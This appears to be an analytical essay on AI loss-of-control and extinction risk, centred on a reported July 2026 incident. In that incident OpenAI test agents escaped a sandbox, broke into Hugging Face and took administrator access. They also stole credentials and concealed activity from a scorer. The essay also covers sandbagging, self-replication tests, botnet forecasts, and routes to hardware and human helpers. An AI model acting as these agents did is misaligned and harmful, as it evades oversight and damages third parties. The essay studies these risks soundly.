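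So far there is little sign of wider aims. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested four earlier models from Anthropic and OpenAI as assistants in a simulated AI company, where a model with an agenda would have good reason to undermine safety research. It confirmed no case of sabotage, and AISI later found none by Astra in similar tests. OpenAI reserves its highest severity level for conduct that belongs to a broader misaligned plan, and none of Astra's conduct in the coding simulation reached it. Astra did worse than Sol on one measure, drawing more flags for searching for credentials. That could be an early form of resource-gathering, or the same eagerness to finish that OpenAI blames for most misconduct in coding.

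### Forecasts of hidden failures

Many safety researchers expect agents to learn to hide their reasoning, and failures would then be harder to see and do more damage. thezvi already thinks that similar test scores from one version to the next indicate that safety is falling behind, because he expects tests to become more misleading and the challenges harder. He expects that monitoring written reasoning will soon have little value in the cases that matter, though he accepts that monitoring a model's actions as well can still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape.

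Narayanan and Kapoor are "cautiously optimistic" that oversight can keep pace, but they say that people will be able to control more advanced agents only with enough investment. In their essay AI as Normal Technology, they call for research on controlling more capable agents, tools that turn existing research into something companies can use, and organisational changes to make sure companies use them. They want the control of AI to become a profession, as cybersecurity did.

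The disagreement is partly about how far oversight depends on understanding a model. Much of what Narayanan and Kapoor propose consists of limits imposed from outside, which don't depend on knowing what the model is thinking. If models' reasoning becomes harder to read, that therefore weakens their forecast less than one that relies on reading it. The Zero Energy result is more of a problem for them, since it involves a model getting past the kind of barrier that outside control requires. AISI has warned that sandboxes and monitoring could become less reliable as models get better at escaping and harder to oversee. Defenders can use the same models to find weak points first, but they have to pay for the work.

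Understanding AI's *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard*, written before the 2026 incidents, made a more confident version of the optimistic case. It argued that organisations could supervise agents much as they supervise employees. Each copy of an agent would work in its own sandbox, with access only to what its task required, and nobody would need to watch it closely. OpenAI's sandbox failed in July when nobody was watching closely, which weakens the claim that close monitoring is unnecessary. But OpenAI had also departed from the advice on limiting access by giving thousands of agents write access to the same package store, so the failure came at least as much from not following the method as from the method itself.

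The same article responds to an objection that Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others made in 2024, that competition might force companies and governments to cut back on expensive human checks as AI becomes faster and cheaper than people. The article argues that organisations can delegate routine work while keeping people in charge of major decisions. Since July, OpenAI has added monitoring that uses significant computing power and has delayed a model. But it did so after a public scandal, and nobody knows how long these measures would last without another one.

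### A system that gives no warning

Some people who expect disaster add that a superior system would give no warning shot, an incident of limited harm that shows that a much worse one is possible. It would behave well until misbehaving was certain to succeed, a pattern that Bostrom called the "treacherous turn". On this view, the July agents got caught because they were not yet clever enough, and a later lack of incidents would not be reassuring.

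The reasoning is coherent, but it can easily become impossible to refute. If bad conduct in tests shows that AI is dangerous, and good conduct shows that AI is hiding its danger, then no test result could ever count against the claim. Probability theory forbids this combination. Let $H$ be the hypothesis that advanced AI will turn on people, and $E$ the observation of misconduct in tests. Then

$$P(H) = P(H \mid E)\,P(E) + P(H \mid \text{not } E)\,P(\text{not } E).$$

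The current estimate of the probability of $H$ is a weighted average of the estimates one would hold after seeing misconduct and after seeing none. If seeing misconduct would raise the estimate, seeing none must lower it, at least a little. Anyone who treats the July attack as evidence for $H$ therefore has to accept that a July without incidents would have been some evidence against it.

thezvi comes close to the difficulty when he discusses the November model's uneven biology results. His best explanation is that the model sensed a test and in effect underperformed. That could be true, and OpenAI did find that GPT-6 Astra can underperform undetected when told to. But high scores would have worried him as well, so a reader needs some further evidence, such as better results on the same questions when the model has no reason to suspect a test.

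A more careful version of the claim avoids the problem by describing what should happen at each stage. On this version, weak systems misbehave openly. As systems learn to recognise tests, they behave better in them but not in settings they take to be real. Only systems well beyond that point show no sign of misbehaviour. Researchers can check the prediction about the middle stage by comparing conduct in tests with conduct in ordinary use, or by examining a model's internal activity instead of its words. They can also train a model to hide something and see whether a separate team finds it, as AISI did in 2025 when it compared ten methods for detecting deliberate underperformance.

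Narayanan and Kapoor's argument for continuity implies that this middle stage will be long, with many partly successful deceptions for people to catch. This is less reassuring because developers train against the failures they catch. If that training mainly removes the visible failures, people could stop seeing failures before the models are safe.

No such test can check for the final stage, at which a system is so capable that it never reveals anything. People may have theoretical reasons to believe in this stage, including instrumental convergence, but they can't cite the July agents as an example, because those agents hid very little from people.

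## What separates leaving a test from lasting loss of control

On 25 July 2026, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, and its technical report describes no agent trying to prevent this. The argument's fifth claim is that a later break-out could lead to a loss of control that people cannot reverse. For that to happen, a system that had escaped its sandbox would still need somewhere to run and the computers or money to keep running. It would also have to keep running after people noticed it, despite all their efforts to stop it.

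### Whether OpenAI lost control in July

People who disagree about whether OpenAI lost control in July are often using different definitions. One of the strictest comes from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Bengio chaired, with advisers nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. It requires AI systems to be operating outside anyone's control, and regaining control to be extremely costly or impossible. The July attack doesn't meet the second condition, because Hugging Face locked the agents out within three days and OpenAI could end the test runs once it tried.

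The report also distinguishes a system's capability to undermine control from its propensity to do so. Active loss of control requires both. In February, the report concluded that current systems showed early signs of the relevant capabilities, but not at levels that could enable a loss of control. The Korea Times contrasts this assessment with the warnings of September. But the assessment was made five months before the attack, and OpenAI has released much more capable models since, so it is weak evidence about the systems of late 2026.

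Gruetzemacher (2026), of the Transformative Futures Institute, uses the same definition for emergency planning and separates cases where regaining control is "extremely costly" from those where it is "impossible". A country that had to shut down much of its internet for a month to remove a hostile system would suffer a disaster, but it would regain control. Only the impossible cases involve the lasting loss of control that the fifth claim requires.

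The UN's scientific panel on AI describes loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system, according to Hindustan Times. This definition does not depend on whether people can later regain control. OpenAI failed for days to direct or constrain its agents, but it never lost the ability to stop them; it did not know an attack was under way. The July incident was therefore a temporary loss of control if any one of the three failures is enough, but not if the definition requires all three.

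The Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence could not have settled the question, because its *Preliminary Report* (2026) came out on 1 July, ten days before the breach of Hugging Face, and the United Nations (2026) expects the first comprehensive report in 2027. But according to Rudaw, the panel did warn that there is no scientific guarantee that AI will remain under human control, and that some systems had resisted attempts to shut them down.

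*AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) presents a scale of warning levels developed for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank. The method comes from intelligence agencies, whose analysts list warning signs in advance and then check which have appeared. The paper lists seven signs, including deception, self-preservation and the unauthorised acquisition of resources. The right-hand column of the table compares each level with the July attack.

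| Level | What it means | The July attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No signs observed | Several signs present |
| 1 | Signs only in research or controlled tests | Began in a test but harmed an outside company |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in production, or several research findings that point to the same sign | The institute's own placing |
| 3 | Several production incidents with a consistent pattern | The models were not in customer use |
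| 4 | Widespread production incidents, three or more signs in one case, strategic concealment, measurable harm | Measurable harm and several signs, but not widespread |
| 5 | Control mechanisms fundamentally compromised, corrective measures ineffective, harm at scale | Corrective measures worked |

The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (6 August 2026) puts the attack at Level 2, along with Anthropic's break-ins and the case in which an agent invented identities during the UK institute's tests. One reason it gives is that the behaviour appeared in deployment as well as in testing. That is doubtful for OpenAI's agents, because only the system they attacked was in production. Its better argument is that all the incidents involved the unauthorised acquisition of resources, and several findings that point to one sign are enough for Level 2. But the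 February paper had already reported all seven signs in production deployments, so the world may have been at Level 2 before the attack.

Other definitions are much looser. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, counted an average of 11.3 loss-of-control incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August, Hindustan Times reports. A bill introduced in the US Congress in 2025 would count any system operating beyond its intended scope, which would include the OpenAI model that posted to GitHub against its instructions. Under the safety report's definition, none of the incidents described so far would count. An argument that starts from eleven incidents a day and ends in permanent loss of control therefore uses the term in two different senses.

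### Somewhere to run

A model can act only while some computer is running its weights. In July the model stayed on OpenAI's machines throughout. The Foundation for American Innovation points out that somebody could therefore have found those machines and shut them down if everything else had failed.

Samuel Hammond, as Astral Codex Ten reports, uses "rogue AI" to mean a system that has escaped its servers and is evading human control. The July agents had not escaped their servers, and they aimed most of their concealment at an automated scorer. A system that meets only one of Hammond's two conditions is easier to deal with than one that meets both. Investigators have a good chance of finding an escaped copy that doesn't hide, and a system that hides on its developer's machines stops when the developer turns them off.

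Hammond's first condition misses some dangerous cases, however. If a developer has published a model's weights, anyone with suitable computers can run a copy, so the model doesn't have to escape from any servers. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a survey of what safety researchers should work on, notes that people could also cause a loss of control deliberately by releasing highly autonomous systems.

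A system might also do better to stay where it is. If agents could run unnoticed inside an AI company, the company would keep supplying them with electricity and chips, and perhaps with more capable successors. OpenAI overlooked a running model in July. It believed by 23 July that it had shut down every workload using the research model's family, but on 29 July it found one more version still running with little traffic. OpenAI does not suggest that any agent arranged this. It was probably an ordinary oversight, but a system trying to stay hidden could exploit a similar one.

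A system that tried to leave would have to copy itself. The UK's AI Security Institute has tested models on the separate tasks needed to set up a working copy of themselves elsewhere. Success rates rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years. The institute cautions that success in these controlled tests does not show that a model could replicate under real conditions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* similarly describes such research as "evidence about specific component capabilities" and not evidence that current systems can cause full loss of control.

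The gap between components and the whole can be large. Suppose that replication takes four steps in a row and that a model manages each one 60% of the time, independently of the others. The chance of completing all four is

$$0.6^4 \approx 0.13,$$

or about one in eight. The real figure could be higher, because an agent can often retry a step that failed. It could also be much lower, because a failed attempt on a real network may alert the people guarding it, and the weights of the best models are among the things their developers guard most closely. Even so, a rise from under 5% to over 60% in two years is fast, and a sceptic who relies on models being bad at these tasks has a weaker case each year.

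### Computers and money

An AI copy outside its developer's control would need powerful chips to run. In *Could AI really take over the internet?*, Cornell computer scientist John Thickstun told CBS News that these chips are in limited supply and that an AI would need human help to get many more.

Agents have so far been better at taking over machines than at getting the money to pay for them. In one of Anthropic's incidents, Mythos 5 tried to publish a software package, which required an account, which required an email address, which required a phone number. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, the model tried and failed to get money for this, then completed the registration using a free email provider. The agent at Alibaba that diverted computing power to cryptocurrency mining came closer to earning an income. But neither case involved nearly enough money to rent the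 hardware for a leading model.

In July, OpenAI's agents took over outside machines and accounts and used them as relays and storage, which takes far less computing power than running the model behind the agents. They also collected credentials for Hugging Face's cloud accounts, which were potentially more useful because such credentials, depending on their permissions, may let the holder rent chips at the owner's expense. OpenAI's account of the attack mentions no attempt to do this, but such theft looks like a more plausible way for an agent to get hardware than earning the money.

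### Staying unnoticed

A system does not have to withstand a response until someone notices it. The July attack is most worrying in this respect, because agents spread through several of Hugging Face's clusters in less than 13 hours and OpenAI took nine days to realise that the agents were its own. A more ambitious system could do a lot in that time.

Hugging Face caught the agents much sooner, partly because it uses AI to monitor its systems. The Institute for Security and Technology calls the company a unique target for this reason and warns that similar intrusions could easily have done more damage at organisations with weaker defences.

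After OpenAI repaired its package store in early July, agents reached the internet again within about a day of testing resuming. These were new agents that OpenAI had launched itself, so the episode does not show that agents survived an attempt to remove them.

A habit seems to have survived. OpenAI says it had trained the agents behind the July message board when an earlier board and a route to the internet existed. Rebuilding the server erased the messages but didn't change the model. This kind of persistence requires no copying or plan, and blocking the route that agents used last time won't remove it. Retraining or withdrawing the model might remove the habit, and OpenAI eventually withdrew the model.

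On 19 July, agents obtained credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. An agent determined to survive would have had an obvious reason to use them to disable the tool, but OpenAI does not report that any agent did.

### An organised response

OpenAI acted quickly once it had made the connection. In the first hours of 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts created by agents and disabled 311 repositories the agents had used to pass messages. The company then blocked the test from running, cut off the research machines' outbound connections and started to rebuild the affected cluster. It extended the halt of 25 July to models derived from the research model. CrowdStrike took part in the response, and OpenAI worked with Hugging Face and the maker of the package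 store.

This is good evidence that a company can shut down hundreds of agents that are not trying to stay on, but almost no evidence about whether it could shut down agents that are. Models have interfered with a shutdown in experiments, but Summerfield and colleagues found that some of these experiments gave the model conflicting instructions. A model that sometimes avoids being shut down in a laboratory is also far from being able to resist several companies and a government.

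OpenAI could also switch everything off without disrupting a service people relied on, because the agents were only taking a test. If agents were running a hospital's records or a bank's payments, turning them off would hurt the people who depended on them, and whoever had to decide might wait for more certainty. A system could therefore become hard to stop without resisting. The Singapore document includes such cases, in which people passively cede control.

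There has been little preparation for a harder case. The Institute for Security and Technology ran two exercises in 2025 on a loss of control at an AI company, and concluded that existing monitoring and response lagged well behind what models could do. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* describes the risks as increasingly plausible and still unaddressed. Gruetzemacher finds very little work on what to do after a loss of control, compared with plenty on preventing one. Better plans would make a serious incident more likely to end as July's did.

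### Russell's account of the attack on OpenAI

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks serious losses of control are already happening. In a November 2026 speech quoted by Hindustan Times, he said the agents escaped, broke into Hugging Face, then "came back and took control of a large part of OpenAI as well." If he is right, the attack went considerably further than a break-out that ended when Hugging Face locked the agents out.

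OpenAI's technical report supports the core of his claim. On 19 July agents gained administrator control of a research cluster in the company's cloud. They got access to the services that manage its secrets and user permissions, and created new connections that may have exposed some internal systems to the internet.

Russell's sequence of events is less accurate. OpenAI says that what agents did to its own systems was not part of the chain of events that led to the Hugging Face intrusion. The takeover happened six days after Hugging Face had locked the intruders out, and a different internal model did part of it, so these were not the same agents returning to OpenAI's systems. But the later agents relied on keys and code that the earlier ones had left behind, so Russell is right that the two events are connected.

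Nobody outside OpenAI can check the claim that the agents controlled "a large part" of its computers. OpenAI does not give the share, and its terms for METR's investigation excluded this episode.

OpenAI's administrators also kept their own access while the agents had powers meant only for administrators. Its responders began stopping the test runs about five and a half hours after the first alert. Until then, OpenAI had lost control of part of a research system, which fits the looser reading of the UN panel's definition of loss of control but falls far short of the safety report's definition.

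The episode does make the Foundation for American Innovation's point about pulling the plug somewhat less reassuring. Someone has to know that there is a problem and which machines to turn off. People normally learn both from the systems that agents were taking over on 19 July.

### Amodei's swarm

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has made the most specific forecast of a larger break-out. In an essay of 12 September 2026, he warned that within 6 to 12 months a swarm like July's "could be capable of taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet". A botnet is a network of hijacked computers run by one controller. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’*, describes the warning as part of Amodei's case for slowing the industry down.

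Amodei's forecast for March to September 2027 is more conditional than most of its headlines. In the passages that Tom's Guide quotes in *Anthropic CEO just issued his biggest AI warning yet*, he calls it a worry and bases it on the accelerating pace of AI development. He imagines a swarm more capable than the July agents but similarly misaligned. He predicts what such a swarm could do, but doesn't say how likely it is to exist or how likely its operators are to fail to stop it.

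He bases this on the July attack, the milder incidents at other companies, including his own, and the speed of progress. These are good reasons to expect more capable agents that sometimes attack the wrong target. The UK institute's later tests, in which OpenAI's newer models broke into a simulated network that had defeated GPT-5.6 Sol, support his claim about the agents' abilities. But the step from 41 servers at one company to the whole internet is very large, and it is the one computer scientists doubt.

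Three days after the essay, Sabin (2026) reported in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* that security experts were unconvinced. One reason, Vishal Misra of Columbia University told CBS News, is that the internet consists of many connected networks, whose millions of routers come from different manufacturers and run different software. "There is no central switch to flip," he said, adding that the internet was built to survive the loss of any part.

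Misra's argument is strong if the attacker has only one or two good tricks. It is weaker if the attacker can find new flaws in many products with little effort, and OpenAI's agents found several previously unknown flaws in the package store within a few weeks. But they were concentrating a huge amount of computing power on a handful of targets. Doing the same for every common type of router and server would take vastly more.

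Thickstun's point about scarce chips also limits the forecast, though less than it first appears, because the hijacked machines in a botnet do not each have to run the model. In July, a small program on Hugging Face's compromised servers checked for new instructions every five seconds, while the model that wrote the instructions ran at OpenAI. A chip shortage therefore limits how many agents can give instructions more than how many machines can receive them.

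But a botnet of this kind still depends on the developer. If OpenAI had switched off its agents, the hijacked servers would have stopped receiving commands, and their owners could have cleaned them up. Amodei's botnet would be "persistent" only if the swarm ran on computers its developer did not control, or if the developer kept failing to notice it. In July, the activity went unnoticed for nine days, but there is no example of a swarm running on computers outside its developer's control.

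Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, told CBS News that an attack larger than July's could happen and that "it doesn't have to be the whole internet to be a disaster". This is a fair reply to critics who focus on the word "entire" in Amodei's forecast. If a swarm held a small fraction of the world's servers for a few weeks, the forecast would be wrong as stated, but the attack would still be far worse than anything in 2026. Amodei put the possible damage at hundreds of billions of dollars. Half a trillion dollars would be less than half a percent of annual world output, so even his forecast describes a very expensive disaster from which people could recover. Worse would follow only if AI then became more powerful without better safeguards.

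## From loss of control to human extinction

Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI and joined its board in September 2026, expects people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they build it without more robust alignment. He is less definite about what would happen next. "If that happens then most people could die," he wrote in a statement quoted in Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). The argument's sixth claim, that a lasting loss of control could end in extinction, is stronger because it involves everyone dying, not just most people. Supporting it requires explaining why a system beyond human control would kill everyone or let them die, and how that could happen. The 2026 incidents provide little direct evidence on either question, so the case for this step is mostly theoretical.

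### Why a superintelligence might kill everyone

Yudkowsky and Soares make the best-known case that losing control of AI would lead to extinction in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that AI systems are grown more than designed, because training adjusts billions of numbers until the outputs score well, and nobody chooses the resulting goals or knows how to identify them from those numbers. They expect those goals to differ from the intended ones, much as natural selection favoured passing on genes but produced people who use contraception. They think a superintelligence would then reshape the world to suit its goals, and that hardly any goals would be best achieved by keeping humans alive and free.

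The system might kill people deliberately to stop them from switching it off or building a rival. It might also kill them as a side effect, by using up what they need to live or by running so much industry that the heat made the Earth uninhabitable. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the question of how it would defeat eight billion people to chess, where a player can be sure of losing to a strong program without being able to predict its moves. Their book also tells a story, meant only as an illustration, in which an escaped model uses money and human helpers until it can manage without them.

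The chess comparison shows that Marcus, who complains that nobody explains how every person would die, can't reasonably demand the exact plan. But a chess program starts with as many pieces as its opponent, whereas a new AI system starts with no factories, no army and no legal right to own anything. The comparison doesn't show how far better planning could make up for that, which is the question in dispute.

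Another objection is that the Earth receives only about one two-billionth of the Sun's light, so a system that could use the rest would lose almost nothing by leaving the planet alone. Even a faint concern for people might then be enough to save them. Yudkowsky replies that a man with $170 billion doesn't give a stranger $77, roughly the same share, just because he would never miss it. That reply works for a system with no concern for people, but it is weaker for one that has learned from human writing and human approval and may have picked up a little concern from them. One of the July agents avoided commands that could have deleted Hugging Face's machines, even while it was using stolen credentials. Nobody knows whether a far more capable system would show the same restraint.

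*The Problem*, an essay from Soares's institute, quotes an interview with Amodei as evidence that the danger is near. He said that AI at a level Anthropic calls ASL-4 could arrive between 2025 and 2028. Anthropic associates that level with AI "unambiguously capable of replicating, accumulating resources, and avoiding being shut down" indefinitely. If such a system existed, the fifth claim would be true, since people could not stop it, but the sixth would still be open.

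### An argument in six premises

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith gives a more cautious version of the argument in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He considers whether misaligned AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070 and assigns a probability to each step. He wrote the report at Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety work, and has since moved to Anthropic, so he now has a professional stake in the subject. Each probability in the table assumes that the premises above it are true.

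| Premise | Probability in 2021 | What a break-out adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that beats the best humans at tasks that bring power, carries out plans, and understands what power over people would achieve | 65% | Some evidence about planning and hacking |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy such systems | 80% | Little |
| 3. Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | The most direct evidence |
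| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | Could raise or lower it |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | Could raise or lower it |
| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | Nothing |

The chance that all six are true is the product:

$$0.65 \times 0.80 \times 0.40 \times 0.65 \times 0.40 \times 0.95 \approx 0.051,$$

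or about 5%. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for scenarios that don't quite fit the premises. He also warns readers to hold the numbers very lightly. When he put in low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending partly on his mood. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, but did not publish new figures for the separate premises.

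Carlsmith's 5% is an estimate of the chance of existential catastrophe, by which he means an event that drastically reduces how good humanity's future could realistically be. Such an event need not kill anyone, so extinction by this route must be less likely than 5%, unless every such disempowerment ends with everyone dead. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), which matches its own claims to his premises, also ends with existential catastrophe.

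Carlsmith explains why loss of control might lead to human extinction. A system could find it useful to kill people who threatened its plans or competed with it for resources, or it could be indifferent to the food, water and climate they depend on. But he also thinks a system could gain power largely by peaceful means, such as selling valuable goods and services. A system that seeks power also need not be willing to use every method of getting it. For example, developers might succeed in training it not to harm people directly but miss subtler kinds of misconduct.

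Astral Codex Ten asked how far a smarter version of the July agents would have gone to hide what it had done. If the researcher about to discover the hack were riding in a driverless taxi, would the agent take over the car and kill him? The essay calls this scenario crazy. The July records don't answer the question, because no agent had a comparable opportunity.

### How much a break-out moves the estimate

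In 2021 Carlsmith listed kinds of early misconduct that "should get us very worried", including lying to people, breaking out of contained environments, gaining unauthorised access to resources and manipulating the source of reward. OpenAI's July agents broke out of containment, stole credentials and planned to fool their scorer. Carlsmith wrote that such behaviour would be important evidence about how well the techniques used to build a system keep it from seeking power, which is the subject of the third premise.

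Suppose, then, that the incidents raise the third premise from 40% to 60% and leave the others alone. The product rises by the same proportion:

$$0.65 \times 0.80 \times 0.60 \times 0.65 \times 0.40 \times 0.95 \approx 0.077,$$

or about 8%. If the incidents made the third premise certain, the product would be about 13%. So on these numbers, even proof that alignment is very hard would leave a catastrophe of this kind unlikely, though 13% would be an appalling risk.

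The first two premises probably need new numbers too. Companies already sell agents and train them to persist at long tasks, so the incentive to build systems that plan is hard to doubt. Treating both premises as certain raises the overall estimate from 5% to about 10% if the third premise stays at 40%, and to about 15% if the third rises to 60%. The increase from 5% to 10% comes from general progress in AI and would be just as justified if Hugging Face had never been attacked.

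A break-out can also lower the estimate, because people may react to it. Carlsmith gave the fourth premise a 35% chance of being false partly because he expected a good number of warning shots before any trillion-dollar failure. Suppose the July attack leads to better controls, which cut the fourth premise from 65% to 50% and the fifth from 40% to 35%. With the third at 60%, the product is

$$0.65 \times 0.80 \times 0.60 \times 0.50 \times 0.35 \times 0.95 \approx 0.052,$$

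which is almost exactly where it started. These figures are invented, but they show why two people can agree that July was bad news about alignment and still disagree about whether it made catastrophe more likely.

*The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones*, an essay on an effective altruism forum, describes becoming more pessimistic for this reason. Its author used to think extinction unlikely, partly because they expected society to react to the danger, but now sees society "mostly not waking up". OpenAI has since reacted to some extent, by delaying a model and adding monitoring. Carlsmith doubts that such reactions would be enough, because penalising a model for lying may teach it only to avoid lies that would be detected. He also points out that climate change remains unsolved, although scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896.

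### The objection to multiplying

In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2021), Soares praises the report as clear and well reasoned but calls its 5% estimate "much too low". Yudkowsky calls what he sees as the underlying mistake the "multiple stage fallacy". If someone divides an event into enough stages and is reluctant to call any of them nearly certain, the product of their probabilities will be small whatever the event. For example, ten stages at 80% each come to about 11%.

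People often add that the premises are not independent. That is true, but it doesn't make the multiplication wrong, because Carlsmith's probabilities are conditional. For any two events, however closely connected,

$$P(A \text{ and } B) = P(A) \times P(B \mid A).$$

The second factor is the hard one to estimate. Judging the fifth premise means imagining a world in which alignment has proved hard, companies have deployed dangerous systems anyway, and those systems have done a trillion dollars of damage. Institutions in that world have already failed several times, so someone who pictures today's institutions instead will set the probability too low.

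Carlsmith knew of this problem and tried to check for it by rewriting the argument with three premises, which he gave probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%. The product was again about 5%. He admits the check is weak, because by then he was used to thinking in terms of six premises. He also replies that an argument with very few premises can hide how many things have to happen.

The complaint that the premises leave out some routes to catastrophe is stronger, and Carlsmith accepts it. He describes an estimate from his premises as a lower bound, because catastrophe could also come from a system that someone built out of scientific curiosity or deployed by accident. The July attack fits his premises badly because the fourth is about deployed systems, and most of the July agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

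Soares prefers a model in which any one of several conditions is enough for catastrophe. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, an encyclopedia entry on the same forum, contrasts this with Carlsmith's model, in which six conditions must all hold. If a good outcome needs five things to go right and each has an 80% chance, all five go right only about a third of the time, so the probability of disaster is about 67%.

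But this framing isn't neutral either. It has the same weakness as the long chain, because a few modest doubts now produce a high estimate of the risk. The underlying disagreement is whether people can correct their mistakes. If they can usually repair one failure before the next, a single failure out of five isn't fatal and Soares's model overstates the danger. If an early failure with a superintelligence is final, his model is the better one.

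### From networks to the physical world

The July agents reached only computers. To kill people on a large scale, a system would have to act through weapons, industrial plants or supply chains, and sceptics point out that someone has to approve an order, load a truck or start a machine. Many dangerous facilities also keep their controls off public networks, so an attacker who could break into any website still couldn't reach them directly.

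Carlsmith, who takes the risk seriously, lists similar limits. Developing new technology can require laboratories, workers and physical experiments, and a large project is hard to hide. A system that outperforms the best individual experts won't necessarily outperform the best organisations, especially if those organisations have trustworthy AI of their own.

The usual reply is that software can get people to act for it. Carlsmith mentions payment (including to people willing to break the law), promises, persuasion and threats. One of the incidents is a small piece of evidence for this. In the UK institute's tests, an agent tried to get past a barrier by inventing identities to press a real person into approving malicious code. However, hurrying a programmer into accepting a change is much easier than recruiting many people for work that would lead to their own deaths, whether or not they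 knew it, and each extra recruit might tell others about the work.

Scott Alexander objects when critics dismiss abilities like these as "magic". He recalls in Astral Codex Ten that people once said AI would become powerful only if someone could magically get billions of dollars' worth of computing power, which companies then got by ordinary methods. His example is a good warning against treating anything difficult as impossible, but it doesn't show that a rogue system could do the same, because the companies had willing investors.

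Automation could weaken the sceptics' case over time. An automated factory or power grid has fewer staff who could refuse an order, and Carlsmith notes that much more of the world's infrastructure may be automated by the time AI is as capable as his premises require. An AI system that still relied on people to run power stations and make chips would have a strong reason to keep them alive. It could do without them only once machines did all of that work, which is a far greater change than a successful hack. Killing everyone is also harder than killing most people, since some live in remote places and others would isolate themselves.

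Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a system's capability, meaning what it can do, from its power, meaning its ability to change its environment. They deny that more capability automatically brings more power, an assumption that runs through much of this debate. People and institutions decide how much authority to give a system, and in safety-critical work they tend to give it slowly. Organisations that predict criminal risk, for example, still mostly use statistical methods that are decades old. After the stock market crash of May 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part, new rules halted trading when prices moved too fast.

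The July attack offers evidence for both sides. The agents started with power that OpenAI had given them, a shared login to the package store. But they then used software flaws they found to make themselves administrators, so within computer networks capability did turn into power without anyone's consent. Nothing comparable has happened with physical machinery, where an intruder usually needs more than a password.

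### Sudden and accumulating risk

The argument so far has assumed that one system, or one group of systems, causes the catastrophe. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls this the "decisive" view, in which an abrupt, large-scale event causes extinction or a decline from which humanity can't recover. She contrasts it with an "accumulative" view, in which many smaller disruptions, such as cyberattacks, disinformation, mass surveillance and job losses, gradually weaken society until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse. None of these disruptions would be existential alone, and the final shock could be fairly modest.

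On the decisive view, the July attack matters mainly for what it suggests about the aims of later systems, and the damage to Hugging Face hardly matters. On Kasirzadeh's accumulative view, the damage itself is important because it is one of many instances of damage to systems that people rely on. The accumulative view doesn't require a superintelligence or a system that wants anything harmful.

But disruptions accumulate only if they arrive faster than people can repair them. Hugging Face, for example, replaced its credentials and rebuilt its compromised machines. An argument from the incidents to collapse would need evidence that such repairs are falling behind, which a count of incidents doesn't provide. The accumulative view also leaves a gap between collapse and extinction. Societies have collapsed many times in history and left survivors. A collapse could be permanent, and therefore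 existential by Kasirzadeh's definition, even if hundreds of millions of people survived.

### The danger from other people

In *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, Franzen (2026) argues that people who use AI to oppress and kill one another are a much greater danger than AI acting alone. He is a technology journalist and says he is not an AI researcher. He doubts that AI will cause human extinction for two reasons. He thinks an AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would also be intelligent enough to value its existence, and that if it did attack, people could fight back with equally powerful AIs on their side.

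The first reason conflicts with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a system could in principle combine any level of intelligence with any final goal. Carlsmith gives the example of a program built to lose at chess, which would only get better at losing if it were made more intelligent. Franzen could still be right about real systems, since the thesis only concerns what is possible, and a model that learns from human writing might well absorb human values. But many July agents attacked Hugging Face even though they understood that they had no permission, which shows that understanding what people value is not enough to make a system act on it.

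Franzen's second reason is better. Hugging Face used AI to detect the July intrusion, and defenders will have more capable models in future. A practical problem is that the commercial models the company first asked to analyse the attack refused.

Even if he is right about misuse, that doesn't make extinction less likely. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues that the fundamental danger is the power superintelligence would give to whoever has it, along with easier access to dangerous technologies. He thinks many people wrongly conclude that there is no existential risk because they find a rogue superintelligence implausible. Carlsmith's estimate leaves out cases in which AI empowers the wrong people, so the risk from misuse would have to be added to it. The break-outs are weak evidence about misuse because a malicious user doesn't need an agent that disobeys, though they do show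 that agents can carry out a long attack, which would help such a user.

### Hubinger's 10%

The estimate that drew most attention in 2026 came from Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team. Coxon had just resigned, claiming that people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct and wrote, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade" (quoted in Newport, 2026, *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*). He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one.

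Hubinger describes his estimate as a personal judgement, and it does not come from a published model. GDN Online noted that he didn't explain how AI would wipe people out. His claim is also much bolder than Carlsmith's. Both men put the chance above 10%, but Hubinger meant the death of all humans within ten years, while Carlsmith meant a broader kind of catastrophe over nearly fifty.

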